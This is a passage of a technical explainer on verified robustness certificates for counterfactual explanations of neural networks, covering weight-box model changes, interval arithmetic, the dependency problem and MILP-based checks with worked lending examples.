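# Verified robustness certificates for counterfactual explanations of neural networks

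## Why a counterfactual can fail after retraining, and what a certificate promises

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is an altered version of a person's data for which a machine-learning model gives the outcome the person wanted. The usual example is lending. A bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who is 25, unemployed and has a low credit rating, and the bank explains that the same application with a medium rating would have succeeded. The applicant starts working to raise the rating, which takes time. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) estimates that gaining 50 points in a credit score takes a few months or longer. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model on newer loans. When the applicant returns with a medium rating, the new model also refuses the application.

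Jiang, Leofante and colleagues use this applicant as their example in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022). They point out that the bank could honour its old advice whatever the new model outputs, though possibly at a cost to itself. If it doesn't, its new decision conflicts with that advice, and Jiang, Leofante and colleagues warn in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that this could leave a lender liable.

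Robustness certificates are meant to rule out this failure in advance. A certificate is a proof or statistical guarantee that a counterfactual keeps its favourable outcome on every, or nearly every, model in a stated set of possible replacements. The first worst-case proofs for neural networks appeared in the 2022 paper. A certificate's value to the applicant depends on whether the bank's next model is in the stated set.

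### The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary

Write x for the original application and M for the base model, the one in use when the bank gives its advice. M assigns each application to class 1 (approve) or class 0 (refuse). The standard counterfactual is the input x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = 1

Here d is a distance, most often the sum of absolute changes in the rescaled features, because minimising that sum tends to leave most features unchanged. The constraint requires the counterfactual to be valid on the model, which means that the model places it in the desired class. Many methods also exclude impossible changes, such as a decrease in age.

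This definition does not take into account the changed model that will later replace M. Minimising the distance from x also places the counterfactual on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's output is exactly at the threshold between refusal and approval. If the nearest counterfactual lay past the boundary, one could move it slightly towards x and keep the approval, because a neural network's output varies continuously with its input, so it would not be the nearest. Retraining that shifts the boundary even slightly the wrong way therefore leaves the counterfactual on the refused side. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes an applicant who raises their income by 10,000 as advised and is still refused because the boundary has shifted.

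Advising a larger change helps a counterfactual survive retraining in a linear model, which has a single boundary. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can fail once a network has even one hidden layer, because moving away from one piece of the boundary may bring the input close to another. In nearly all the paper's experiments, distance from the original input accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how often changed models invalidated a counterfactual. Some counterfactuals gave inconsistent outcomes up to 94% of the time.

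A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real data. The usual measure is the local outlier factor (LOF), which is the average local density of the counterfactual's k nearest training records divided by the counterfactual's own local density. A point's local density is one divided by its average distance to its k nearest training records. If the distance to a neighbour is smaller than that neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest record, the larger distance is used instead. A score near 1 indicates an inlier, and a score of 10 means that the neighbours are in regions about ten times denser than the counterfactual's.

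In experiments on four datasets, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured LOF scores, where lower is better, of between 1.05 and 1.34 for counterfactuals picked from real training records, and between 6.9 and 23.1 for those from ROAR, an optimisation method from 2021. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) instead converts the LOF to +1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier before averaging, so higher is better in its results.

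### A network with nine parameters

A small network from the 2024 paper is enough to show what a change of weights does. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Every connection carries a weight and every unit has a bias, a constant that it adds. A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, sums them, adds its bias and applies the ReLU function, which replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit does the same without the ReLU, and a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), then squeezes the raw result z into a number between 0 and 1. The network approves at 0.5 or above, which happens exactly when z is zero or more. The margin is this raw output z for the desired class, measured from the threshold. With all three biases at zero and the paper's six weights, the margin is:

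z = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

The application [1, 2] has z = −1 and a sigmoid output of 0.27, so it is refused. One of its nearest counterfactuals is [2, 2], which has a margin of zero. The paper's counterfactual, [2.1, 2], is slightly farther from the application and has a margin of 0.1 and an output of 0.525.

We can measure how far a changed model is from the base model by taking a norm of the changes in all nine parameters. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The table gives all three norms for two changed models and adds a more distant counterfactual, [2.5, 2].

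| Model | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity norm | Margin of [2.1, 2] | Margin of [2.5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Output weights moved from 1 and −1 to 0.95 and −1.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.105 | 0.275 |
| All nine parameters moved by 0.05 against the applicant | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.665 | −0.325 |

Both changed models lie in the weight box of radius δ = 0.05. This box contains every model with the same architecture whose weights and biases each differ from the base model's by at most δ, which is the same as an infinity-norm distance of at most δ. It has infinitely many members. The counterfactual [2.5, 2] remains valid when two weights change but fails when all nine do, although no parameter changes by more in the second case.

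Some authors, including Ganesh and colleagues, define the set of changed models by the 2-norm instead. Every model within a 2-norm distance of δ also lies in the box of radius δ, so a guarantee for the box also holds for this smaller set. A guarantee for the smaller set does not necessarily cover the box. The last model in the table, for example, is in the box but outside the smaller set, at a 2-norm distance of 0.15. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. In a network with 10,000 parameters, moving each parameter by 0.05 gives a 2-norm distance of 5.

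### What retraining changes

Lenders replace models for reasons that include new data, adjusted training settings, a new architecture, and the removal of records that have expired or that a customer wants deleted (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024, *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*). For a certificate, where the new training run starts matters most.

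Incremental retraining starts from the base model's weights and updates them on newer data with a few steps of gradient descent, each of which adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. The run begins at the centre of the weight box, so a bound on weight change is at least a natural way to describe it.

Retraining from scratch discards the old weights and starts again from initial values, usually random ones. The lender may train on the old records, on the old and new records together, or on the same records with a different random seed. Leave-one-out retraining uses the old data with a little of it missing. Black and colleagues change a single record, while Jiang and colleagues (2024) remove 1% of the data.

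Measuring change by weights has a weakness when a model is retrained from a random initialization. Swapping the two hidden units of the small network, together with their connections, leaves its function unchanged but moves it an infinity-norm distance of 2 from the base model, forty times the radius of the box above. With random initialization, a given role can end up in a different unit on each run, so a retrained model can lie far outside the box and still make the same decisions. The 2024 paper acknowledges that an upper bound on the weight differences is unrealistic for complete retraining.

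The distance between parameters is undefined for networks of different width or depth, because their parameters have no one-to-one match. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) therefore compares models through their predictions. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of change: a new seed, resampled training data, deleted records, added records, flipped labels, different training settings, a different architecture, and random weight perturbations of bounded size. Only the last stays within a weight box by construction.

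### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee in this field states, with some level of confidence, that a given counterfactual gets the desired outcome from at least a certain share of the models in a change set, which is the set of changed models that the guarantee covers. A worst-case certificate guarantees the outcome for every model in the set and needs no confidence level. A statistical certificate might state a share of 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, the values that Marzari and colleagues use, which allows up to one model in 200 to refuse the applicant.

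The share and the confidence are easy to confuse. A statistical check examines a finite sample of models, which may by chance include none of the harmful ones. The confidence limits the chance of being misled in this way, here to one in a thousand. The share describes the change set and depends on how the check draws its models. A share of 99.5% among random points in a weight box means a 99.5% chance that the bank's next model will approve the loan only if the bank picks that model at random from the box.

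A claim that a counterfactual is "robust to retraining" has no definite meaning unless it names the set of model changes it covers. Stępka and colleagues start from the premise that no counterfactual can withstand arbitrarily large changes, since a model that refuses everybody invalidates all of them. Because a certificate covers only a named set of changes, a counterfactual can fail in practice without contradicting it. If the certificate covers a weight box and the bank switches to a wider network, the guarantee was correct but did not apply, as Kostrzewa and Zięba insist.

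The worst-case check that issues certificates can err in two ways. It is sound if every counterfactual it certifies is valid on the whole change set, and complete if it certifies every counterfactual that is valid on that set. An unsound check gives the applicant false assurance. A sound but incomplete check fails to certify some good counterfactuals, so the bank may recommend a larger change than the applicant needed to make.

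Some methods compute a range that contains the outputs of all the models in the change set. If the whole range lies above the threshold, the counterfactual is certified. If the range straddles the threshold, either some model in the set really does give an output below it, or the calculation has overestimated the range. Jiang and colleagues withhold the certificate in both cases. This keeps the check sound but makes it incomplete, because a robust counterfactual can be denied a certificate when the range is too wide. Marzari and colleagues object that the search then moves on to counterfactuals that are less plausible and require larger changes to the input.

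In both of their papers, Jiang and colleagues also use "sound" to describe a change set in which every model still refuses the original application. Otherwise, the applicant might have gained approval after retraining without changing anything.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) introduced ROAR, a method that predates certificates, in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. ROAR alternates between finding the bounded weight change most harmful to a candidate counterfactual and moving the candidate to withstand that change. For a neural network, it does this on a local linear surrogate, a simple linear model fitted to the network's behaviour near the applicant's data, and it may miss the best solution. Upadhyay et al. tested the resulting counterfactuals on a few models retrained on corrected, later or geographically different data. Success on those models does not prove that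 the counterfactuals would stay valid on other retrained models, just as [2.5, 2] survived one change to the small network but failed under another.

Later work has produced several kinds of evidence. A worst-case proof covers every model in a weight box and often relies on a solver for combinatorial problems. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) write that purely heuristic methods, including gradient-based ones, do not readily supply such formal certificates, and they name scalability as the main difficulty. A statistical certificate relies on a test of sampled models and does not claim to cover every model.

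Other guarantees are theorems that hold under assumptions about retraining. Hamman and colleagues, for example, let the weights change freely but assume that the changed model's output at any input equals the base model's on average and varies little near real data. The theorem cannot establish whether a bank's retraining satisfies such assumptions. Finally, researchers can retrain models and count how many counterfactuals remain valid on them. These counts apply only to the models in the experiment, though those are models that training actually produced.

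## Bounding every model in a weight box with interval arithmetic

A weight box holds infinitely many models, so nobody can test a counterfactual on each one. Interval arithmetic covers them all in one calculation. It replaces each weight with the interval of its possible values and computes with intervals instead of single numbers from the input to the output. The resulting interval contains the margin of every model in the box. If its lower end is zero or more, every model in the box approves the application.

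### The worst case for a linear model

A linear model, such as logistic regression, has no hidden units. Its margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias:

z(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose retraining changes each weight wᵢ by an amount eᵢ and the bias by e₀, with none of these changes larger than δ in size. The margin of the counterfactual x′ then changes by e₁x′₁ + … + e_d x′_d + e₀. A single term eᵢx′ᵢ can fall no lower than −δ|x′ᵢ|, which it reaches when the weight moves by δ against the sign of x′ᵢ. The bias term can fall no lower than −δ. No two terms share a parameter, so one model in the box can have all of them at their minimum. The lowest margin in the box is therefore:

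z(x′) − δ(‖x′‖₁ + 1)

Here ‖x′‖₁ is the 1-norm of the counterfactual, the sum of the absolute values of its features. The check certifies x′ exactly when its margin on the base model is at least δ(‖x′‖₁ + 1). *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) uses the same worst model, written as θ − α·sgn(x), where θ is the weights and α is the radius.

The 1-norm in this formula measures how far the counterfactual lies from zero, whereas the effort required of the applicant depends on how far it lies from the original application. A feature with a large recorded value therefore makes a certificate harder to get even if the applicant does not change that feature. The required margin also depends on the features' units, so a radius means little without them. In their 2022 experiments, Jiang and colleagues rescaled continuous features to lie between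 0 and 1, so each one adds at most δ to the margin. If a lender instead recorded income in dollars, that feature alone could add tens of thousands of times δ.

The formula also shows which changes help the applicant. Moving feature i away from zero by t adds at most |wᵢ|t to the margin and raises the required margin by δt. The move can help only if |wᵢ| is larger than δ, because otherwise the feature's weight is zero or has the opposite sign in some model in the box. If such a feature starts at zero, the optimal algorithm in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) leaves it there.

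Jiang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a logistic model with two inputs, weights of −1 and 1, and no bias, so its margin is x₂ − x₁. With a radius of 0.1, the first weight can lie anywhere in [−1.1, −0.9] and the second anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. Because the model has no bias, the "+ 1" drops out of the formula, and the margin at any point x can rise or fall by 0.1 times the 1-norm of x. The table shows this calculation for the refused application and two counterfactuals.

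| Input | Base margin | Largest change | Margins in the box | Outputs after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.7, 0.5], the application | −0.20 | 0.120 | [−0.320, −0.080] | [0.421, 0.480] |
| [0.7, 0.7] | 0 | 0.140 | [−0.140, 0.140] | [0.465, 0.535] |
| [0.7, 0.86] | 0.16 | 0.156 | [0.004, 0.316] | [0.501, 0.578] |

The counterfactual [0.7, 0.7] lies on the decision boundary and fails the robustness test because some models in the box don't assign it the desired class. The more distant [0.7, 0.86] passes with a margin of 0.004. If the first input stays at 0.7, the second must be at least 0.856, compared with 0.7 for the base model alone. If the model also had a bias that could move by 0.1, the second input would have to be at least 0.967.

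### Model shifts, Δ-robustness and strict Δ-robustness

Jiang and colleagues define a model shift as a function that turns the base model into another model with the same architecture and at least one different parameter. A shift is plausible if the p-norm distance between the two models is at most δ, and Δ is the set of all plausible shifts. With p = ∞, the resulting models fill the weight box. "Plausible" here means only that the shift is within this bound. It doesn't refer to the plausibility of a counterfactual or imply that retraining would produce the shift.

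If the p-th powers of the absolute values of all the parameter changes add up to at most δᵖ, no single parameter can change by more than δ. Each parameter of a changed model therefore lies in [θᵢ − δ, θᵢ + δ], where θᵢ is its value in the base model. The interval abstraction is the base model with each parameter replaced by its interval.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) introduced the interval neural network in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* as a way to shrink a network before verifying it. They merge several units of a layer into one and use intervals to cover the differences between the merged weights. In their example, four connections with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 run between two pairs of units. Merging each pair leaves one connection with the interval [14, 22], which is the range from 7 to 11 multiplied by two, because one unit now stands in for two. The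 solver did not finish on the full version of an aircraft collision avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units each, but it could compute output ranges for merged versions. Jiang and colleagues instead keep every unit and use the intervals to represent possible retraining.

For each input, the interval abstraction produces an output interval [l, u] after the sigmoid. It classifies the input as 1 if l is at least 0.5 and as 0 if u is below 0.5. Otherwise, the class is undefined. A counterfactual is Δ-robust if the abstraction classifies it as 1. Equivalently, the lower bound on the margin must be at least zero, which is how *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) states the test.

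By these rules, the class of [0.7, 0.7] in the logistic example is undefined because its output interval contains 0.5. That interval is [0.465, 0.53], not [0.45, 0.53] as the 2024 paper states. The paper also mistakenly assigns the input to class 0, which would require every model in the box to classify it as 0, but some classify it as 1. The paper's conclusion still holds, since a counterfactual with an undefined class is not Δ-robust.

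Strict Δ-robustness also requires the change set to be sound in the sense of Jiang and colleagues, so the abstraction must still classify the original application as 0. If a model approved both x and x′, the advice would explain nothing, because there would be no refusal to change. In the logistic example, the outputs for [0.7, 0.5] stay below 0.5, so [0.7, 0.86] is strictly Δ-robust.

The extra condition can fail for reasons unrelated to the counterfactual. If the logistic model had a bias that could move by 0.1, the margin of the original application would range from −0.42 to 0.02. Some model in the box would then approve the application, so no counterfactual for this applicant could be strictly Δ-robust at that radius. When the original refusal is narrower, a strict certificate is possible only at a smaller radius.

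In 2022, Jiang and colleagues built the condition into Δ-robustness and limited the radii in their main experiments to satisfy it. They relaxed it in an appendix because only a few models in Δ might approve the original application. In their 2024 paper, they separated the two notions and noted that many uses don't need the strict one. That seems right for lending, where the applicant wants to know whether the changes will secure the loan and loses nothing if a later model would also have approved the original application.

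### A network with two outputs

The 2022 paper illustrates the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. One output is a score for approval and the other a score for refusal, and the higher score decides. (The paper labels the two classes 0 and 1.) On the base model, the hidden units and scores are:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

approval = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂, refusal = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂

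The application [1, 2] has an approval score of 0 and a refusal score of 1. The counterfactual [2.1, 2] has scores of 0.1 and 0, so the base model approves it.

Suppose every weight can move by up to 0.1 while all biases stay at zero as in the paper's example. A weight of 1 becomes [0.9, 1.1] and a weight of −1 becomes [−1.1, −0.9]. The two weights of 0 become [−0.1, 0.1], so connections that had no effect in the base model can now affect the output.

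The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. The ReLU is an increasing function, so it can act on each end separately. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) apply these rules layer by layer to networks with interval weights and biases, to bound the effect of altered training data. They state that each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as its ordinary counterpart.

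For the counterfactual [2.1, 2], the calculation runs as follows:

- Before the ReLU, the first hidden unit has a lower end of 0.9 × 2.1 − 1.1 × 2 = −0.31 and an upper end of 1.1 × 2.1 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.51. After the ReLU, h₁ lies in [0, 0.51].
- The second hidden unit lies in [−0.51, 0.31] before the ReLU and in [0, 0.31] after it.
- The approval score is [0.9, 1.1] × [0, 0.51] + [−0.1, 0.1] × [0, 0.31]. Its lower end is 0 − 0.031 = −0.031 and its upper end is 0.561 + 0.031 = 0.592.
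- The refusal score is [−0.1, 0.1] × [0, 0.51] + [0.9, 1.1] × [0, 0.31], which gives [−0.051, 0.392].

The two score intervals overlap, so the check issues no certificate. A certificate requires the lowest approval score to exceed the highest refusal score. The next table gives the same calculation for the original application, the paper's second counterfactual [2.6, 2], and a slightly nearer point [2.5, 2] that is not in the paper.

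| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Approval score | Refusal score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 0 | [0.70, 1.30] | [−0.130, 0.130] | [0.630, 1.430] | Refused |
| [2.1, 2] | [0, 0.51] | [0, 0.31] | [−0.031, 0.592] | [−0.051, 0.392] | Undefined |
| [2.5, 2] | [0.05, 0.95] | 0 | [0.045, 1.045] | [−0.095, 0.095] | Undefined |
| [2.6, 2] | [0.14, 1.06] | 0 | [0.126, 1.166] | [−0.106, 0.106] | Approved |

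For [2.6, 2], the lowest approval score of 0.126 exceeds the highest refusal score of 0.106, so every model in the box approves it. Every model also refuses the original application, which makes the certificate strict.

The result depends on the biases staying at zero. Jiang and colleagues leave biases out of their definition of distance for readability but include them in their implementation. If all four biases in this network could also move by 0.1, [2.6, 2] would fail the check, and the first input would have to exceed 3 to pass.

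### Where the bounds become too wide

Both [2.1, 2] and [2.5, 2] have an undefined class, but only [2.1, 2] fails on some models in the box. If the weights into h₁ move to 0.9 and −1.1 and the weights into h₂ move to −0.9 and 1.1, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.31, and the refusal score is higher. For [2.5, 2], h₂ is always zero, so the approval score exceeds the refusal score by h₁ times the difference between two output weights. This difference is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and h₁ is at least 0.05, so the approval score is higher by at least 0.04 for every model in the box.

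The check misses this because it bounds the two scores separately. It computes the lowest approval score with h₁ at 0.05 and the highest refusal score with h₁ at 0.95, but h₁ can't have both values in the same model. When the second input is 2, every model in the box approves once the first input exceeds 2.44, but the check succeeds only above 2.57.

Bounding the difference between the scores directly solves this problem. Because the two scores have independent output weights, their difference is a single output whose weight on h₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and whose weight on h₂ lies in [−1.2, −0.8]. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) does the same for networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs, folding the last layer into the comparison to obtain tighter bounds. Bounding score differences is now the standard formulation in that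 field, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The binary classifiers in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem because they have only one output.

Interval arithmetic is exact if each uncertain quantity appears only once in the calculation, but may not be if any appears more than once. When each appears once, all of them can take their worst values together, so some model in the weight box attains the bound. This is true of the linear model and of a network with one hidden layer and one output, because each weight into a hidden unit affects the margin only through that unit, and the output uses each hidden unit once.

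The nine-parameter network from the previous section confirms this. With a radius of 0.05 and biases that can move, interval arithmetic gives the counterfactual [2.1, 2] a lowest margin of −0.665, which is exactly the margin of the model in which all nine parameters move in the direction that lowers the margin. For positive a, the lowest margin of a point [a, 2] is 0.85a − 2.45, so [2.9, 2] is Δ-robust and [2.8, 2] is not. The networks in the main experiments of the 2022 paper also had one hidden layer and one output, so this calculation would have given exact bounds for them without a solver.

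A second hidden layer breaks the pattern. Take a network without biases whose single input is fixed at 1. The input feeds a unit h with a weight of 1. This unit feeds two others, g₁ with a weight of 1.5 and g₂ with a weight of 1, and the margin is g₁ − g₂. The base margin is 0.5. When every weight can move by 0.1, the intervals are:

- h lies in [0.9, 1.1].
- g₁ lies in [1.4, 1.6] × [0.9, 1.1] = [1.26, 1.76].
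- g₂ lies in [0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21].
- The lower bound of the margin is 0.9 × 1.26 − 1.1 × 1.21 = −0.197.

The check withholds the certificate, although every model in the box approves. The bound of −0.197 comes from setting h to 0.9 where it feeds g₁ and to 1.1 where it feeds g₂. In any one model, h has a single value, so the margin equals h times a factor of at least 0.9 × 1.4 − 1.1 × 1.1 = 0.05. The true lowest margin is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

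Researchers call this the dependency problem. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes it exactly for networks without activation functions, again with fixed weights and an uncertain input. The true output width depends on the absolute values of the product of the weight matrices, but layer-by-layer propagation takes the absolute values of each matrix before multiplying. It therefore adds effects of opposite sign that should partly cancel. In the example above, each unit increase in h changes the margin by 1.5 through g₁ and by −1 through g₂. With the later weights at their base values, an uncertainty of 0.1 in h changes the margin by at most 0.05, but the layer-by-layer bound allows 0.25.

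Several methods recover some of the lost precision. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) carries formulas through the network along with the numbers. In its example, two units compute 2x + 3y and x + y from inputs x and y, and the output is their difference. Subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y and an output interval of [6, 16], whereas plain interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated and gives a much looser interval. Sosnin and colleagues adapt CROWN, an algorithm that propagates linear bounds, to networks whose weights are intervals, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) still describes dependency as a fundamental issue for this whole family of methods, including those with more elaborate bounds. A mixed-integer linear program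 avoids it by giving each unit one variable, which has the same value everywhere the unit's output is used.

The choice of norm can also loosen the bounds, even before any propagation. When Δ uses the infinity norm, the box contains exactly the changed models that Δ allows, but with any other norm it also contains models that Δ does not allow, as the previous section showed for the 2-norm. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the infinity norm in their experiments.

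For a linear model, the effect of this looseness is easy to compute. The largest possible fall in the margin is δ times a norm of the counterfactual, with an extra entry of 1 if the model has a bias. Measuring weight changes in the infinity norm gives the sum of the absolute entries, the 2-norm gives the square root of their summed squares, and the 1-norm gives the largest absolute entry. In the logistic example, the counterfactual [0.7, 0.82] has a margin of 0.12. At a radius of 0.1, the margin can fall by up to 0.152 for the box, 0.108 for the 2-norm and 0.082 for the 1-norm. A check that uses the box would therefore reject this counterfactual, even though a lender concerned only with weight changes within a 2-norm distance of 0.1 could safely recommend it.

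Kyaw and colleagues measured how the set of allowed model changes affects counterfactuals for logistic regression. Their counterfactuals minimise a "price", the loss on the worst allowed model plus a weighted cost of the recommended changes. On German credit data with a radius of 0.5 and the lower of their two cost weights, the average price was 0.20 when they bounded the 1-norm of the model change and 0.62 when they bounded the infinity norm. With a radius of 0.1 and the higher cost weight, the averages were closer, at 0.68 and 0.80. The 1-norm bound protects the applicant against fewer models, so its lower price doesn't show that it is the better choice.

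Their paper also claims an optimal algorithm for every finite p, arguing that the worst model differs from the original in only one weight. This is true for p = 1 but not in general for larger p. For the input [1, 1] and a 2-norm radius of 0.1, changing one weight can lower the margin by 0.1, while changing both weights equally can lower it by 0.141.

This looseness also explains why two definitions of Δ-robustness differ. Marzari and colleagues call a counterfactual Δ-robust if it stays valid under every shift in Δ, while Jiang and colleagues define the term through the output of the interval abstraction. A counterfactual that meets the interval definition always meets the other one, but the converse is not always true. For example, the point [2.5, 2] in the two-output network stays valid under every shift in Δ but fails the interval test in the 2022 paper.

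### More than two classes

With several classes, the model computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. The interval abstraction assigns an input to class c if the lower bound of that class's score is at least as high as the upper bound of every other score. If no class qualifies, the result is undefined. A counterfactual is Δ-robust for a target class if the abstraction assigns it to that class, and strictly Δ-robust if the abstraction also assigns the original input to its original class. Jiang and colleagues believe they are the first to explicitly define robustness to model changes for the multiclass setting.

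Their example extends the nine-parameter network to three outputs and drops the biases:

s₁ = h₁ − h₂, s₂ = 0.5h₂, s₃ = h₂ − h₁

Here h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂). The input [2, 2] belongs to class 2, and the counterfactual [3, 1] targets class 1. With a radius of 0.05, the scores before the final softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, are:

| Input | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 |
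|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2] | [−0.60, 0.60] | [0.70, 1.32] | [−0.60, 0.60] |
| [3, 1] | [1.40, 2.60] | [0.20, 0.82] | [−2.60, −1.40] |

For the original input, the lower bound of class 2 is 0.70, above 0.60, the most that any other class can reach. For the counterfactual, the lower bound of class 1 is 1.40, above the other classes' upper bounds of 0.82 and −1.40. The counterfactual is therefore strictly Δ-robust for class 1.

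Comparing separate intervals loses little accuracy in this case. The smallest possible lead of class 1 over class 2 is 0.60, and the separate bounds give 0.58. In the two-output network, the same shortcut left a robust counterfactual without a certificate. Using an exact solver to bound each class separately, as the 2024 test does, does not remove this looseness, because the bounds for different classes can come from different models. Minimising the target's lead over each rival would remove it, and would take one fewer optimisation problem because the target needs no bound of its own.

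## Exact worst-case checks and the search for certified counterfactuals

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An MILP with one variable per hidden unit avoids the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues adapt an MILP from Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal to test whether a counterfactual is Δ-robust, and build search methods that use the test.

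### A program for the lowest margin

The program examines one fixed counterfactual. Each hidden unit has a real variable v for its output and a binary variable ξ, which is 1 if the unit is off and 0 if it is on. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the outputs of the previous layer, w₁, …, wₙ the unit's base weights and b its base bias. K is a large constant, which the literature usually writes as M (hence the name "big-M constraints"). Every hidden unit must satisfy four constraints:

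1. v ≥ 0
2. v ≤ K(1 − ξ)
3. v ≤ Σ(wᵢ + δ)vᵢ + (b + δ) + Kξ
4. v ≥ Σ(wᵢ − δ)vᵢ + (b − δ)

Constraint 1 holds because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Constraint 2 forces the output v to zero when the unit is off. When the unit is on, the constraint only requires v to be at most K, which excludes nothing if K is large enough. Constraint 3 limits v to the largest weighted sum that any weights in the box can produce. If the unit is off, that sum may be negative, so the constraint adds K to remove the limit. Constraint 4 keeps v at or above the smallest weighted sum, so it allows a unit to be off only if some weights in the box bring the sum to zero or below.

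The output unit has no ReLU, so it needs only constraints 3 and 4 without the K term. Its variable is the margin, which the solver minimises. The counterfactual is Δ-robust if the minimum is zero or more. Linear constraints cannot express the final sigmoid, but the program can leave it out because the sign of the margin decides the class.

Because vᵢ is never negative, the weighted sum is smallest when every weight is at the bottom of its interval and largest when every weight is at the top. Fixing the weights at these endpoints keeps both sums linear in the remaining variables. If the weights were variables too, each product wᵢvᵢ after the first layer would multiply two unknowns, and the constraints would no longer be linear.

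This step is exact. In any solution of the program, if a unit is on, its v lies between the smallest and largest sums, so shifting its weights and bias by some common amount between −δ and δ produces exactly v. If the unit is off, a shift of −δ brings the sum to zero or below, and the ReLU outputs zero. No two units share an incoming weight, so these shifts never conflict, and together they define a model in the box. Conversely, any model in the box gives values that satisfy all the constraints. The minimum is therefore the true lowest margin. When a counterfactual fails, the solution also identifies a model in the box for which it fails.

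In the two-layer example from the previous section, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.197. The program represents h with a single variable, so it finds the true minimum of 0.045, which certifies the counterfactual.

The solver has to decide only some of the binary variables. With a fixed counterfactual, the largest weighted sum of a first-layer unit is a known number, and its sign determines whether to treat the unit as on or off. The solver chooses only in later layers, at units whose largest sum can be positive or negative depending on the units before them. The networks in the 2024 experiments had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units, so at most 20 binary variables were left to the solver in any check.

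The check is exact only if the constant K is large enough. Too small a value excludes models that belong to the box and can produce a false certificate. Interval arithmetic gives a safe value because its bounds are never too narrow. The check is also exact only for the infinity norm, since with any other norm the box contains models outside the lender's change set.

The constraints printed by Jiang and colleagues assume non-negative inputs. When a feature is negative, a larger weight makes the product smaller, so wᵢ + δ belongs in constraint 4 and wᵢ − δ in constraint 3. Suppose a linear model has two weights of 1, a bias fixed at −0.4 and a radius of 0.1, and the counterfactual is [1, −0.5]. The printed constraints give a lowest margin of 0.05, but the true value is −0.05, so the certificate would be false. The published experiments avoid the problem by rescaling continuous features to lie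 between 0 and 1. A lender that standardises its features to a mean of zero would need to swap the bounds for every negative value. Only the first layer needs this correction, because ReLUs make all later inputs non-negative.

### Asking for more distant candidates

The program can check a counterfactual but not find one, so its simplest use is as a filter. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues generated 20 varied counterfactuals for each of five applicants whom a home-equity credit model had refused. Fewer of the 100 passed the check as the radius grew. Filtering does not help an applicant whose candidates all fail.

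Their iterative wrapper keeps asking for new candidates. It takes a base method that produces ordinary counterfactuals, tests the first result, and stops if it passes. Otherwise, it changes a setting so that the next candidate can be farther from the application, and tests again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The setting depends on the base method:

- A gradient method from 2017 minimises the squared gap between the model's output and a target probability, plus a weighted distance. The wrapper raises the target by 0.1 at a time until it reaches 1, and tries four distance weights at each target.
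- Proto, another gradient method, steers the search towards typical members of the desired class. The wrapper raises the lead that the desired class must have over the other, also by 0.1 at a time.
- A MILP method finds the nearest input whose margin on the base model is at least ε. The wrapper raises ε by 0.2 at a time, up to 20.

The nine-parameter network shows what the last of these does. Its margin is max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), and the application is [1, 2]. At a radius of 0.05, with biases that can move, the lowest margin in the box near the points considered here is:

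0.85x₁ − 1.15x₂ − 0.15

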